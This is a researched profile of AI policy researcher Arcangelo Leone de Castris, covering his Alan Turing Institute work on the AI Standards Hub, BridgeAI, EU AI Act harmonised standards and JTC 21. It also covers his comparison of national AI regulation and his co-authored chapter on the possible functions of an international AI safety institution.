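# Arcangelo Leone de Castris: career and research on AI standards and governance

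## Who is Arcangelo Leone de Castris, and what has he done at the Alan Turing Institute?

Arcangelo Leone de Castris is a researcher in AI law and policy who has worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, since at least 2023. He was a Research Manager in its Public Policy Programme in March 2026, the date of the latest record of him there. He led the Institute's AI governance work for BridgeAI, a publicly funded programme that helps businesses adopt AI, and supported the AI Standards Hub, which the Institute runs with partner organisations. He has also contributed as an expert to JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the EU's 2024 AI Act.

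AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and organisations try to steer how people build and use AI. In *International trends in AI governance*, a 2023 post, Leone de Castris wrote that too much regulation could stifle innovation, while a lack of clear rules could let harmful uses through. Much of his work at the Institute has been on turning general duties, such as managing risk or being transparent, into steps that a company can follow and an outsider can check. His publications also compare how governments regulate AI, and a 2024 chapter with C. Thomas considers what an international AI safety institution could do.

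### Standards and the AI Standards Hub

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets out a shared way of doing or measuring something. Its use is normally voluntary. In AI, standards set out best practices, according to *AI Standards Hub*, a page by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the procedures by which an organisation controls the AI it makes or uses. A company that adopts it finds and closes the gaps between its current practice and the standard. It can then seek certification from an outside assessor. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that such assessors are competent. Standards are slow to write because they require consensus. *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, by the Dutch measurement institute VSL,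 contrasts the time that standards take with the speed at which AI advances.

The AI Standards Hub aims to help people navigate these documents and take part in writing them. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory set it up under the UK's National AI Strategy, with government support. The Turing announced on 12 October 2022 that the hub was ready for use, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *UK launches new AI Standards Hub for the development of AI* (2022).

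Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables with groups including AI start-ups, large corporate buyers, regulators and consumer organisations, and surveyed more than 300 interested people. The AI Standards Hub team wrote in its launch post that every group rated the importance of standards above the amount of thought it had given them so far, and that most of those consulted had very little experience of standardisation. These findings are fair evidence of a gap in knowledge. The partners took them as proof of demand, but people who answer a survey about standards are more likely than most to care about them.

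The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four lines:

- an observatory, whose main part is a searchable database of published standards and of those still in preparation (nearly 300 at the launch);
- community and collaboration, through workshops, live events and online forums;
- knowledge and training, both in how standards bodies work and in the content of AI standards;
- research and analysis, such as surveys of the field and policy recommendations.

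Leone de Castris's 2023 post, which the Hub published on its website, fits the last of these.

Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023), an outside evaluation of the pilot phase, was favourable. Nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards, though a count of newcomers on standards committees would be stronger evidence than opinion. The Hub has since grown more international. It held its first Global Summit in London in March 2025 with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the non-profit Partnership on AI, and a second in Glasgow a year later. By then UKAS was one of its partner organisations.

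### Education and earlier work

Leone de Castris came to this field from law and politics. The fullest biography of him is a speaker profile published for a November 2025 conference by GRC World Forums, which organises events on governance, risk and compliance. He holds master's degrees in law from Bocconi University in Milan, in political science from the College of Europe in Bruges, and in social sciences from the University of Chicago. He spent one year at Chicago as a scholar on Fulbright, the US government's international exchange scheme.

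He has also been a parliamentary assistant at the European Parliament in Brussels and programme director at Macao, an independent art venue in Milan. His GRC World Forums profile gives no dates for the degrees or for either job, so their order is uncertain, and it does not name the member or group he assisted in Parliament. Speakers often supply such profiles themselves. There is no particular reason to doubt this one, but it is the source for nearly everything known about his life before the Turing.

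### His titles at the Turing

He appears to have no staff page on the Institute's website, so his job titles there have to come from other sources. The earliest dated title is "Researcher", in the byline of his 2023 post. He finished the post between 31 May, the date of a Chinese government announcement it mentions, and 27 July, the date the AI Standards Hub gives for its last update.

The Alan Turing Institute's *BridgeAI* page on GitHub, a site where teams share code and documents, gives a more junior title, listing "Arcangelo Leone, Research Assistant, Public Policy Programme" among the contributors. The page has no date, but the listing cannot be older than 2023, when BridgeAI began. It may well describe the same post as the byline, since people also use "researcher" loosely for anyone who does research.

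In November 2025, GRC World Forums described him as both "AI Governance Manager" and Research Manager. Research Manager is probably his formal title, because the AI Standards Hub also uses it in its undated staff list. According to that list, he works in the Public Policy Programme and leads the Turing's AI governance offerings for BridgeAI. He was promoted between the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2025.

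### BridgeAI and its governance strand

Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, launched the BridgeAI programme in 2023 with £100 million of public money. The programme originally targeted agriculture, construction, the creative industries and transport, which had been slow to take up AI. Innovate UK delivers it with the Turing, BSI, the technology innovation centre Digital Catapult and the Hartree Centre, a public centre for high-performance computing.

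The support a business gets depends on how far along it is. Digital Catapult's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026), a review of the programme's third year, describes the main offers. A small firm at the start of its planning can get up to 16 hours with one of the Turing's Independent Scientific Advisors, for help with anything from technical choices to governance. A firm with data and a definite problem can apply for a voucher worth up to £15,000, which buys up to 31 days of specialist time at the Hartree Centre, for example to test whether an idea is feasible or to build a first working version. Grants pay for AI developers to work with companies that have a problem to solve. BSI trains small firms in ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards, and sends some of them a consultant for three days to compare their practice with the standard and draw up a plan.

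By the end of 2025, according to Digital Catapult, BridgeAI had supported more than 5,000 organisations and allocated £74.6 million in grants. The Turing's advisors had helped 252 companies, from 483 applications. BSI's standards work was much smaller, with 171 small and medium-sized firms taking its training and 20 receiving consultancy. The review's headline figure of more than 820 AI projects is uncertain, because its page on the grant competitions lists 417 funded projects and 824 supported organisations.

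Digital Catapult is one of the delivery partners, and most of its figures measure activity. The closest evidence of results comes from the firms' own reports. In the advisory scheme, 69% of small and medium-sized firms said they had made measurable technical or organisational progress. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of that progress they would have made anyway.

The governance strand, which Leone de Castris came to lead, drew on the Hub to help these businesses navigate AI policy, regulation and standards. Small companies need this help because they seldom employ anyone to follow draft laws or standards committees. There is little public record of the strand's work, but on 31 January 2024 the Hub hosted an hour-long BridgeAI webinar on the UK government's main AI governance initiatives and their future direction.

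A later workshop is an example of the Turing's teaching for businesses, although it may have come from another of its BridgeAI teams. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised the three-hour online session, run by the Institute on 23 October 2025, under the title *AI Challenges and Consequences*. Participants from small firms would be introduced to explainability, fairness and privacy, then work in groups on a case involving generative AI and try to identify the risks to the business and society. The Institute had adapted the session from its on-demand course on AI risks. Neither event listing names Leone de Castris, so his part in the teaching is unknown.

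### Colleagues

The colleague with the clearest link to him is Florian Ostmann. The GitHub page lists Ostmann as head of AI governance and regulatory innovation at the Turing and leader of the BridgeAI governance team. Leone de Castris is among the contributors, as is Shakir Laher, also of the Public Policy Programme. Anastasia Shteyn was programme manager for the governance strand. Ostmann also led the Institute's work on the Hub before he moved to the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *Dr Florian Ostmann*. By November 2025 Leone de Castris led the governance work for BridgeAI, but it is not clear whether he took over directly from Ostmann.

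C. Thomas, his co-author on the 2024 chapter, is probably Chris Thomas, a former Senior Research Associate at the Turing who led research for the Hub on standards for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. His LSE staff profile, *Chris Thomas*, lists him at the same LSE institute as Ostmann but does not mention the chapter, so this identification is based on the name, employer and subject.

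### Recent appearances and current position

The most recent dated events in his career are two conference appearances. GRC World Forums listed him for a 45-minute session on 13 November 2025 called "When Trust Breaks Down: The Governance Lessons of the Capita Breach", about a data breach at the British outsourcing company Capita. The session was on the conference's cyber stage, slightly outside his usual subject. There is no published account of what he said.

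He returned to AI standards at the Hub's second summit, in Glasgow, where he joined a panel on AI risk management on 17 March 2026, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* programme. The other panellists came from Google DeepMind, the trade association techUK, the AI governance company Credo AI and SaferAI, whose James Gealy co-leads the JTC 21 project on a European risk management standard. The panel's brief was to compare emerging standards for identifying and reducing AI risks with organisations' experience of trying to apply them.

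The programme calls him a Research Manager at the Turing, though he may not have held that title at the time of the panel. The AI Standards Hub seems to reuse one profile for each speaker, since Ostmann's entry has the same wording in the 2026 programme and the *Global Summit 2025* programme. A later edit to a profile could therefore change the title shown beside an older event, but not the event's date.

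In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Leone de Castris's employer, asking for a new focus on defence, national security and sovereign AI capabilities. The chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down in September. *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, in Computer Weekly, reports that the Institute then closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction, but does not name them. The science programme that followed in October has three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*).

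AI governance and standards are not among the three, but that does not show that he has left. The Glasgow panel came five months after the new programme, and the Institute sent other people to the summit too. Its policy fellow Christopher Nathan helped to open the event, and Adam Sobey, one of its mission directors, sat on the closing panel. The Institute was evidently still a partner in the Hub. BridgeAI's future is also uncertain. In a foreword to Digital Catapult's review, Sara El-Hanfy of Innovate UK announces a next phase that will reach more of the economy, but she does not mention the Turing's governance work.

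The pressure on the Institute continued through 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds it, published the findings of an independent review, which judged the Institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* set September 2026 as the date for a plan. By 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) had cited a review that found "positive progress". None of these accounts mentions Leone de Castris or the Public Policy Programme, and it is not publicly known whether he has stayed at the Institute since the Glasgow summit.

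## How does he compare governments' approaches to AI, and what part do standards play?

Leone de Castris compares governments mainly by how far they rely on binding law. In his 2023 post for the AI Standards Hub, he called an approach "hard" if a country uses laws and regulations to set legally enforceable requirements for AI. Countries with "soft" approaches tend to avoid compulsory, top-down frameworks. Standards are voluntary, but the EU, one of his hard cases, relies on them to supply the technical detail of its AI Act.

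### The 2023 comparison

The post reported early findings from a survey of nine jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, India, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Leone de Castris placed four of them in the hard group. Canada and China already had enforceable rules, while the EU and Brazil were still legislating.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in April 2019, requires public bodies that use AI in administrative decisions to respect principles such as transparency and procedural fairness. A much broader bill, the AI and Data Act, had been before Parliament since June 2022 and would have set rules scaled to risk across the economy. Leone de Castris expected the detailed regulations to take at least two years after the bill's approval.

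China's rules applied to private organisations. They limited recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter media. In April 2023 China became the first country to propose a regulation aimed at generative AI. It would require models to be "accurate and true", embody core socialist values and avoid discrimination by race, faith or gender. A draft of a general AI law was due to go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

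The EU was close to adopting the AI Act, and the European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI products get redress. Brazil had a draft law that borrowed the EU's risk-based method, but no timetable for passing it.

The "hard" label covers very different kinds of rules. Canada's directive binds the government's own departments, while China's rules bind companies, so a business could face heavy duties in China and almost none in Canada. The group also includes both laws in force and drafts that might not have become law. Leone de Castris acknowledged much of this, writing that no country follows a purely hard or soft approach and that countries under the same label can differ fundamentally. He still thought the simplification was useful for policymakers trying to look ahead.

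He promised a second post on soft approaches, but the AI Standards Hub lists only part 1, and there is no sign that part 2 appeared. His reasons for leaving the other five jurisdictions out of the hard group are therefore not public.

His forecast for the EU was fairly accurate. He expected the Act to be adopted in early 2024 and to take effect two years later. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, and most of the rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. According to the online *AI Governance Primer*, the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and the EU now deals with AI liability through its revised product liability rules.

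South Korea has moved closer to the hard group. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper proposing a more detailed taxonomy of AI regulation, notes that the country unveiled an AI Basic Act around January 2025. In the same month, the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and replaced it with one about removing barriers to American leadership. A two-way classification can therefore go out of date within two years, even if it was right when he made it. A full test of his classification would also have to include the final outcomes of Canada's bill, China's draft law and Brazil's bill.

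### The country profiles

The Alan Turing Institute's series of country profiles is a slower and more systematic comparison. As the institute's *AI governance around the world* (2025) explains, every profile uses the same framework, which covers a jurisdiction's aims and principles, its definitions of the relevant technologies, its main policy initiatives and how its standards system works. The profiles draw only on primary sources, such as laws, national strategies and records of public investment, and describe each system without judging which model works best.

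Because the profiles rely on official documents, they are easy to check and compare. But these documents record what a government has enacted or promised, and are a poor guide to whether anyone enforces the rules or what companies and campaigners think of them.

Leone de Castris wrote the EU profile, the only one in the series that can safely be credited to him. Its third version is dated 8 August 2025. In *AI Governance around the world*, Leone de Castris (2025) describes the EU's approach as "harder" than that of most other jurisdictions. This comparison fits his earlier caveat better than two fixed categories do.

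He also stresses the reach of the EU's rules, which apply to products sold in the European market and to some products not sold there that affect people living in the EU. British companies therefore have a practical reason to follow European law. In March 2024 the AI Standards Hub hosted a BridgeAI webinar on what the Act meant for UK businesses, though the listing does not name the speakers.

A Bulgarian government website carries a short summary of the profile. The summary, *Управление на изкуствения интелект по света* (2025), presents the Act, its standards and their global influence as a main theme.

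### How a standard gains legal force

Leone de Castris treats standards as central to the EU's system. The AI Act states what a provider must achieve, and harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, give the technical detail. Adopting them is voluntary, but companies that do so gain a presumption of conformity, meaning the law presumes that their product meets the requirements those standards cover.

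The European Commission describes how a standard reaches that point:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, saying which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. For AI, two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do the drafting through their joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies.
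3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, after consulting the public on a draft.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity.

A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published carries a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has accepted it and its reference appears in the Official Journal, though it may be good engineering advice before then.

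The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and AI providers' quality management systems. All ten concern "high-risk" AI, meaning uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as a high-risk use. A company that sells such software will have to run a risk management system, which broadly means finding ways the software could harm people, reducing those risks and checking the result. For example, the software might mark down applicants with career breaks, which would put many women at a disadvantage.

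Without a harmonised standard, the company has to choose its own method and be ready to persuade the authorities that it satisfies the Act. With one, it can follow the standard's clauses and keep evidence that it did. An annex shows which legal requirement each clause covers. If an authority still thinks the company has broken the risk management rules, the authority has to prove it.

That protection is limited. Following a risk management standard would not show that the company's training data or human oversight were adequate, since those are separate requirements. An authority can also rebut the presumption. For a small firm, the main benefit is probably not having to work out for itself what a general legal duty means in practice.

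Meeting an international standard does not always give a firm the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which BridgeAI teaches to small firms, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. A British firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be well prepared for the Act, but the certificate does not mean the firm is presumed to comply.

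### His role in JTC 21

Leone de Castris has both described this process and taken part in it. In November 2025 GRC World Forums listed him as an expert contributing to harmonised standards for the Act within JTC 21. There is no public record of which standard he worked on, which working group he joined, what he proposed or which national body he entered through.

JTC 21 is large, so the title of expert alone is little evidence of a person's influence. About 200 experts from some 25 countries work directly in the committee, and more than 1,000 others take part at national level, according to *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, a presentation by the committee's chair (Hallensleben, 2025).

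### Missed deadlines and the amended Act

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and moved the deadline to August, but they missed that too.

EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act, arrived in October 2026 and covers quality management for providers of AI systems. The Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference was in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month, including the one on risk management that the recruitment company would need.

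By then the EU had changed the law to allow for the delay. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The main dates are now:

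| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

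The recruitment company has until December 2027 and does not yet know what the final risk management standard will require. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It pointed them instead to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Is the process too slow?

Two missed deadlines and a change in the law are strong evidence that the original timetable was unrealistic. Hallensleben attributed the delays partly to technical difficulties, since JTC 21 was writing standards at the frontier of research and had to reconcile specialists in safety and in security, who work in different traditions. He also blamed some participants for trying to renegotiate the Act through the standards, and others for putting their own interests above the need for a timely compromise.

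The standards bodies responded by allowing procedural exceptions, adding secretarial staff and setting up a group to keep the standards consistent. In September 2025 Hallensleben expected most drafts to go out for consultation by February 2026 and to have mature content by the middle of that year. Only one standard had been published by October, which suggests that these measures helped less than he had hoped, although final approvals were always going to come after the drafting.

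Work on AI standards may not be unusually slow for Europe. The Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). About three and a half years passed between the first request for AI standards and the first accepted standard. If the average counts from the same starting point, JTC 21 was faster than average, and lawmakers were wrong to expect the work to take about two years. The proposal would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for cases where standards are not ready.

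Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the Act itself, arguing that the EU regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and "only bought (itself) more time". Better standards could make the demands easier to understand but could not remove them.

### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, objects instead that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public cannot see who is involved. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

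The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the group cited the later *Public.Resource.Org* case to argue that the principles of openness and transparency must apply to them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

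The European Commission accepted in its reply to the Ombudsman that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results. It said seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must also report to it every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. However, the Commission said the standards bodies decide the technical content. It described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it had no power to interfere in the substance if a standard met the legal requirements.

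This defence is weakest on the experts' affiliations. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for them, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether a committee is balanced, and outsiders cannot easily prove or disprove the claim of corporate dominance.

On 30 April, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), wrote that her team needed to ask Commission officials whether they had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. On 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case and found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Anjinho still wanted the process to be more open, and two days later her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

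### Can technical standards protect fundamental rights?

The Act follows the EU's model for product safety law, in which legislators set the aims and technical experts fill in the details. This division is easier to defend when the standard covers the strength of a bolt than when it covers discrimination in hiring. Someone writing a standard for CV-sorting software may have to decide how to measure unfair treatment and how much of it to allow, which are partly political choices.

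The Commission seems to have recognised the problem. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) compared how it deals with three sets of standards bodies, using policy documents, conference observations and ten research interviews. They found that Commission officials intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree by joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Most of their sources would speak only off the record, so readers cannot check some of the claims. However, the Commission's own account to the Ombudsman also describes regular participation in those meetings.

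Hennessy and Mügge see a dilemma in this. The EU needs outside experts to write detailed rules, but the rules are too political for it to give up control. If it steers the experts too firmly, it may damage the independence that gives European standards their credibility. This makes the critics' demands harder to meet, since stronger public control could make the standards more legitimate in one way but less so in another.

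Hallensleben attributes that legitimacy to the committee's consensus. He told his audience that a standards committee produces both a set of documents and an agreement among "all relevant stakeholders", including companies and civil society groups that differ on fundamental points. This is a reasonable defence if civil society has enough people and money to take part throughout, but a list of the interests represented is not evidence that it does.

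After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can also object to a harmonised standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its reference in the Official Journal.

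## What could an international AI safety institution do, in his account?

In *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, Leone de Castris and Thomas (2024) divide the work of such an institution into three domains: technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking and governance. They wrote it as a book chapter and posted it online on 31 August 2024. They see a new international body as one option among others, and think that breaking existing bodies down into functions also helps governments see what tools they already have.

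The chapter deals with a risk that crosses borders, since a model built in one country could help someone in another make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. The EU's harmonised standards, by contrast, help a company show that its product meets the law of one market.

### The missing process

Leone de Castris and Thomas start from the frameworks for responsible AI that international groupings such as the OECD, the G7, the G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe had begun to develop. They call these frameworks important first steps, but find that there is still no institutionalised international process for identifying and assessing AI capabilities that could cause harm.

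A government could support both the G7 and Council of Europe frameworks and still not know whether the newest model can help someone make a chemical weapon. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and the companies report on their own compliance through the OECD. The Council of Europe produced the first treaty on AI and adopted HUDERIA, a method the Turing helped to create for assessing the impact of AI systems (Rachovitsa, 2025, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*).

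Thomas is probably Chris Thomas, who, according to LSE, represented the UK in one of the Council of Europe's AI policy groups and contributed to the Council's impact assessment.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 filled part of the gap. About 100 experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries, including China and the US. But a report on the state of the science can't replace testing a particular model before its release.

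### Where the functions come from

To identify possible functions, Leone de Castris and Thomas looked at international bodies that deal with safety in neighbouring policy areas and at the new AI safety institutes in the UK and the US. These institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks.

One of the international bodies was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and counts the chapter among those that use the IAEA as a model. She also groups the chapter with proposals that combine features of several organisations, such as the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and CERN,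 the European physics laboratory.

A precedent shows that states once cooperated, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so on AI. Hatz collects the usual objections to an "IAEA for AI". Software changes quickly and spreads widely, so inspectors would find it harder to track than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear research. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the IAEA itself has had trouble enforcing its rules.

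Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it can show what will not work. This defence suits the chapter's method, because borrowing functions one at a time makes it possible to keep the IAEA's role in setting standards and leave out its inspections. The safety institutes offered less evidence because both were less than a year old when the chapter appeared. They had shown what governments wanted from such a body but not yet how well it worked.

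### The three domains

The chapter's abstract names the domains without listing the functions in each, but similar proposals suggest what they could include.

Technical research and cooperation could take place in a shared laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes one that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models so they could work on making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse.

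Safeguards and evaluations probably include tests for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator gets access to a model, sets it tasks such as finding security holes in software, and judges whether the model's help would make a real attack easier. "Safeguards" is ambiguous here. The IAEA uses the word for checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while AI developers usually use it for the protections that stop a model from answering harmful requests. An institution would need the cooperation of a few companies to test those protections, and a treaty to inspect data centres.

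The institution's support for policymaking and governance could include advising governments and helping to write standards. A small country's regulator could then adopt tests others had designed instead of inventing its own. The regulator would first have to know what kind of document it was getting. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people broadly agree that standards for the most advanced AI are important, but often leave unclear what they mean by "standards".

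### Why treat the functions as modules?

Leone de Castris and Thomas look at international bodies from a "modular perspective", as sets of functions that governments could separate and recombine. Suppose governments want early warning of models that could help someone make a chemical weapon. That would require designing the tests, running them on each new model and explaining the results to ministers. One agency could do all three, or a standards body could agree the method, national institutes could run the tests and a UN panel could report on the findings.

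In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Oxford's AI governance institute brought together specialists in AI and international relations, who reached similar conclusions. The first idea to emerge was that no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The effects of AI are harder to measure than those of climate change, and more entangled with rivalry between states.

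Dividing the work among more forums requires more staff. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper by another US think tank, warns that the OECD, the International Organization for Standardization and other groups already compete for the time of a few government experts. A modular system could therefore leave the same people attending more meetings, with nobody responsible for the system as a whole.

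### Four rival models

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had discussed much of the same material a year earlier. They listed eight functions, from safety research to controlling the chips and other inputs that AI needs, and grouped them into four possible institutions. The table matches each one with the chapter's closest domain, based on the domains' names.

| Model in Ho and colleagues | Main work | Precedents | Nearest domain |
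|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Policymaking and governance support |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Safeguards and evaluations; policymaking and governance support |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None obvious |
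| AI Safety Project | Carry out large-scale safety research | CERN | Technical research and cooperation |

The two approaches are closer than they appear in the table. Ho and colleagues also say that existing organisations could take on these roles and that one institution could combine several of them. They do not claim that their grouping is the best.

The Collaborative differs most clearly, because it would spread the benefits of AI to countries that cannot afford to develop it. This also matters for safety, since access to AI is one of the few things an international body could offer a poorer country in return for accepting its rules.

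### Access, participation and speed

Any institution that tests models needs access to them. Companies have reason to be wary of granting it, because an outsider could copy a model's weights (the numbers set in training) or work out how to rebuild it. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop evaluations while using a model remotely, as a customer would, whereas those who study its internal workings need the weights, but may not need the latest model. The access problem is therefore a stronger objection to a shared research laboratory than to a testing body.

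States also need a reason to take part. A government may fear that rivals will cheat, that inspectors will pass its secrets to their own governments, or that the rules will lock in another country's lead. Hatz cites a RAND study which concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, for the last of these reasons.

Ho and colleagues suggest rewards and penalties. Members could get access to advanced AI or computing power, and they could refuse AI imports from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that do not meet ICAO's requirements. These incentives would work best on countries that need to buy AI or sell it abroad. They would have much less effect on the US or China, which have large home markets and their own leading developers.

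Speed is the third problem. The EU's AI standards came late, and a global body would have to get more governments to agree. Ho and colleagues suggest that such a body could work with faster expert groups, and that a few leading AI states could deal with urgent risks first. They acknowledge that this small group may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

The modular approach helps most with speed, since national institutes can start testing without waiting for a treaty. It does little to persuade an unwilling company or government. Some researchers hope to work around this problem by monitoring hardware, because advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, as Hatz notes, and monitoring them does little once a developer has released a model's weights.

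### Who tests for dangerous capabilities now?

National institutes do most government testing, and the UK's has been the strongest. The UK created the first institute after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives its budget as £100 million until 2030. By November 2025, according to Rachovitsa, seven other countries had followed: the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. She calls the UK institute the only well-resourced one. It has tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and its partnerships with leading AI companies give it access to their models.

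The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, created in 2024 to share resources and run joint evaluations, handles the international part of the work. It resembles the modular arrangement in the chapter, in which a light structure connects functions that already exist in each country. Oxford Martin School's *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* reports that participants at a July 2024 workshop had already suggested that such a network could coordinate the institutes' testing and their work on standards.

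The network's membership rules affect who holds power as well as how efficiently the network works. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposed that only countries with an established institute or an equivalent body should have full decision-making powers. Countries at an earlier stage could join working groups and use some shared resources. That would keep the network expert and fairly quick, but most of the countries that AI affects would have no vote.

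Politics has weakened the network since the chapter appeared. In 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and that June the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues that both now concentrate on security, meaning threats from malicious actors, and give less attention to accidents and harm to society. The two governments proposed renaming the network as well, but the other members refused. The US then stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, while the UK helped lead both.

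The narrower focus probably harms research on bias or discrimination more than tests for dangerous capabilities, since weapons and cyberattacks are security problems under any definition. The absence of the US is more serious because many leading developers are American. The network can still develop common methods without the US, but may find it harder to apply them to the models that matter most.

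### The UN's proposal

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to hold talks on a broader multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

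Most of this list fits the chapter's second and third domains, but it omits the first, joint technical research. Guterres also drew comparisons with neighbouring fields, as Leone de Castris and Thomas had. He told the Security Council the next day that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because their makers had to answer for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

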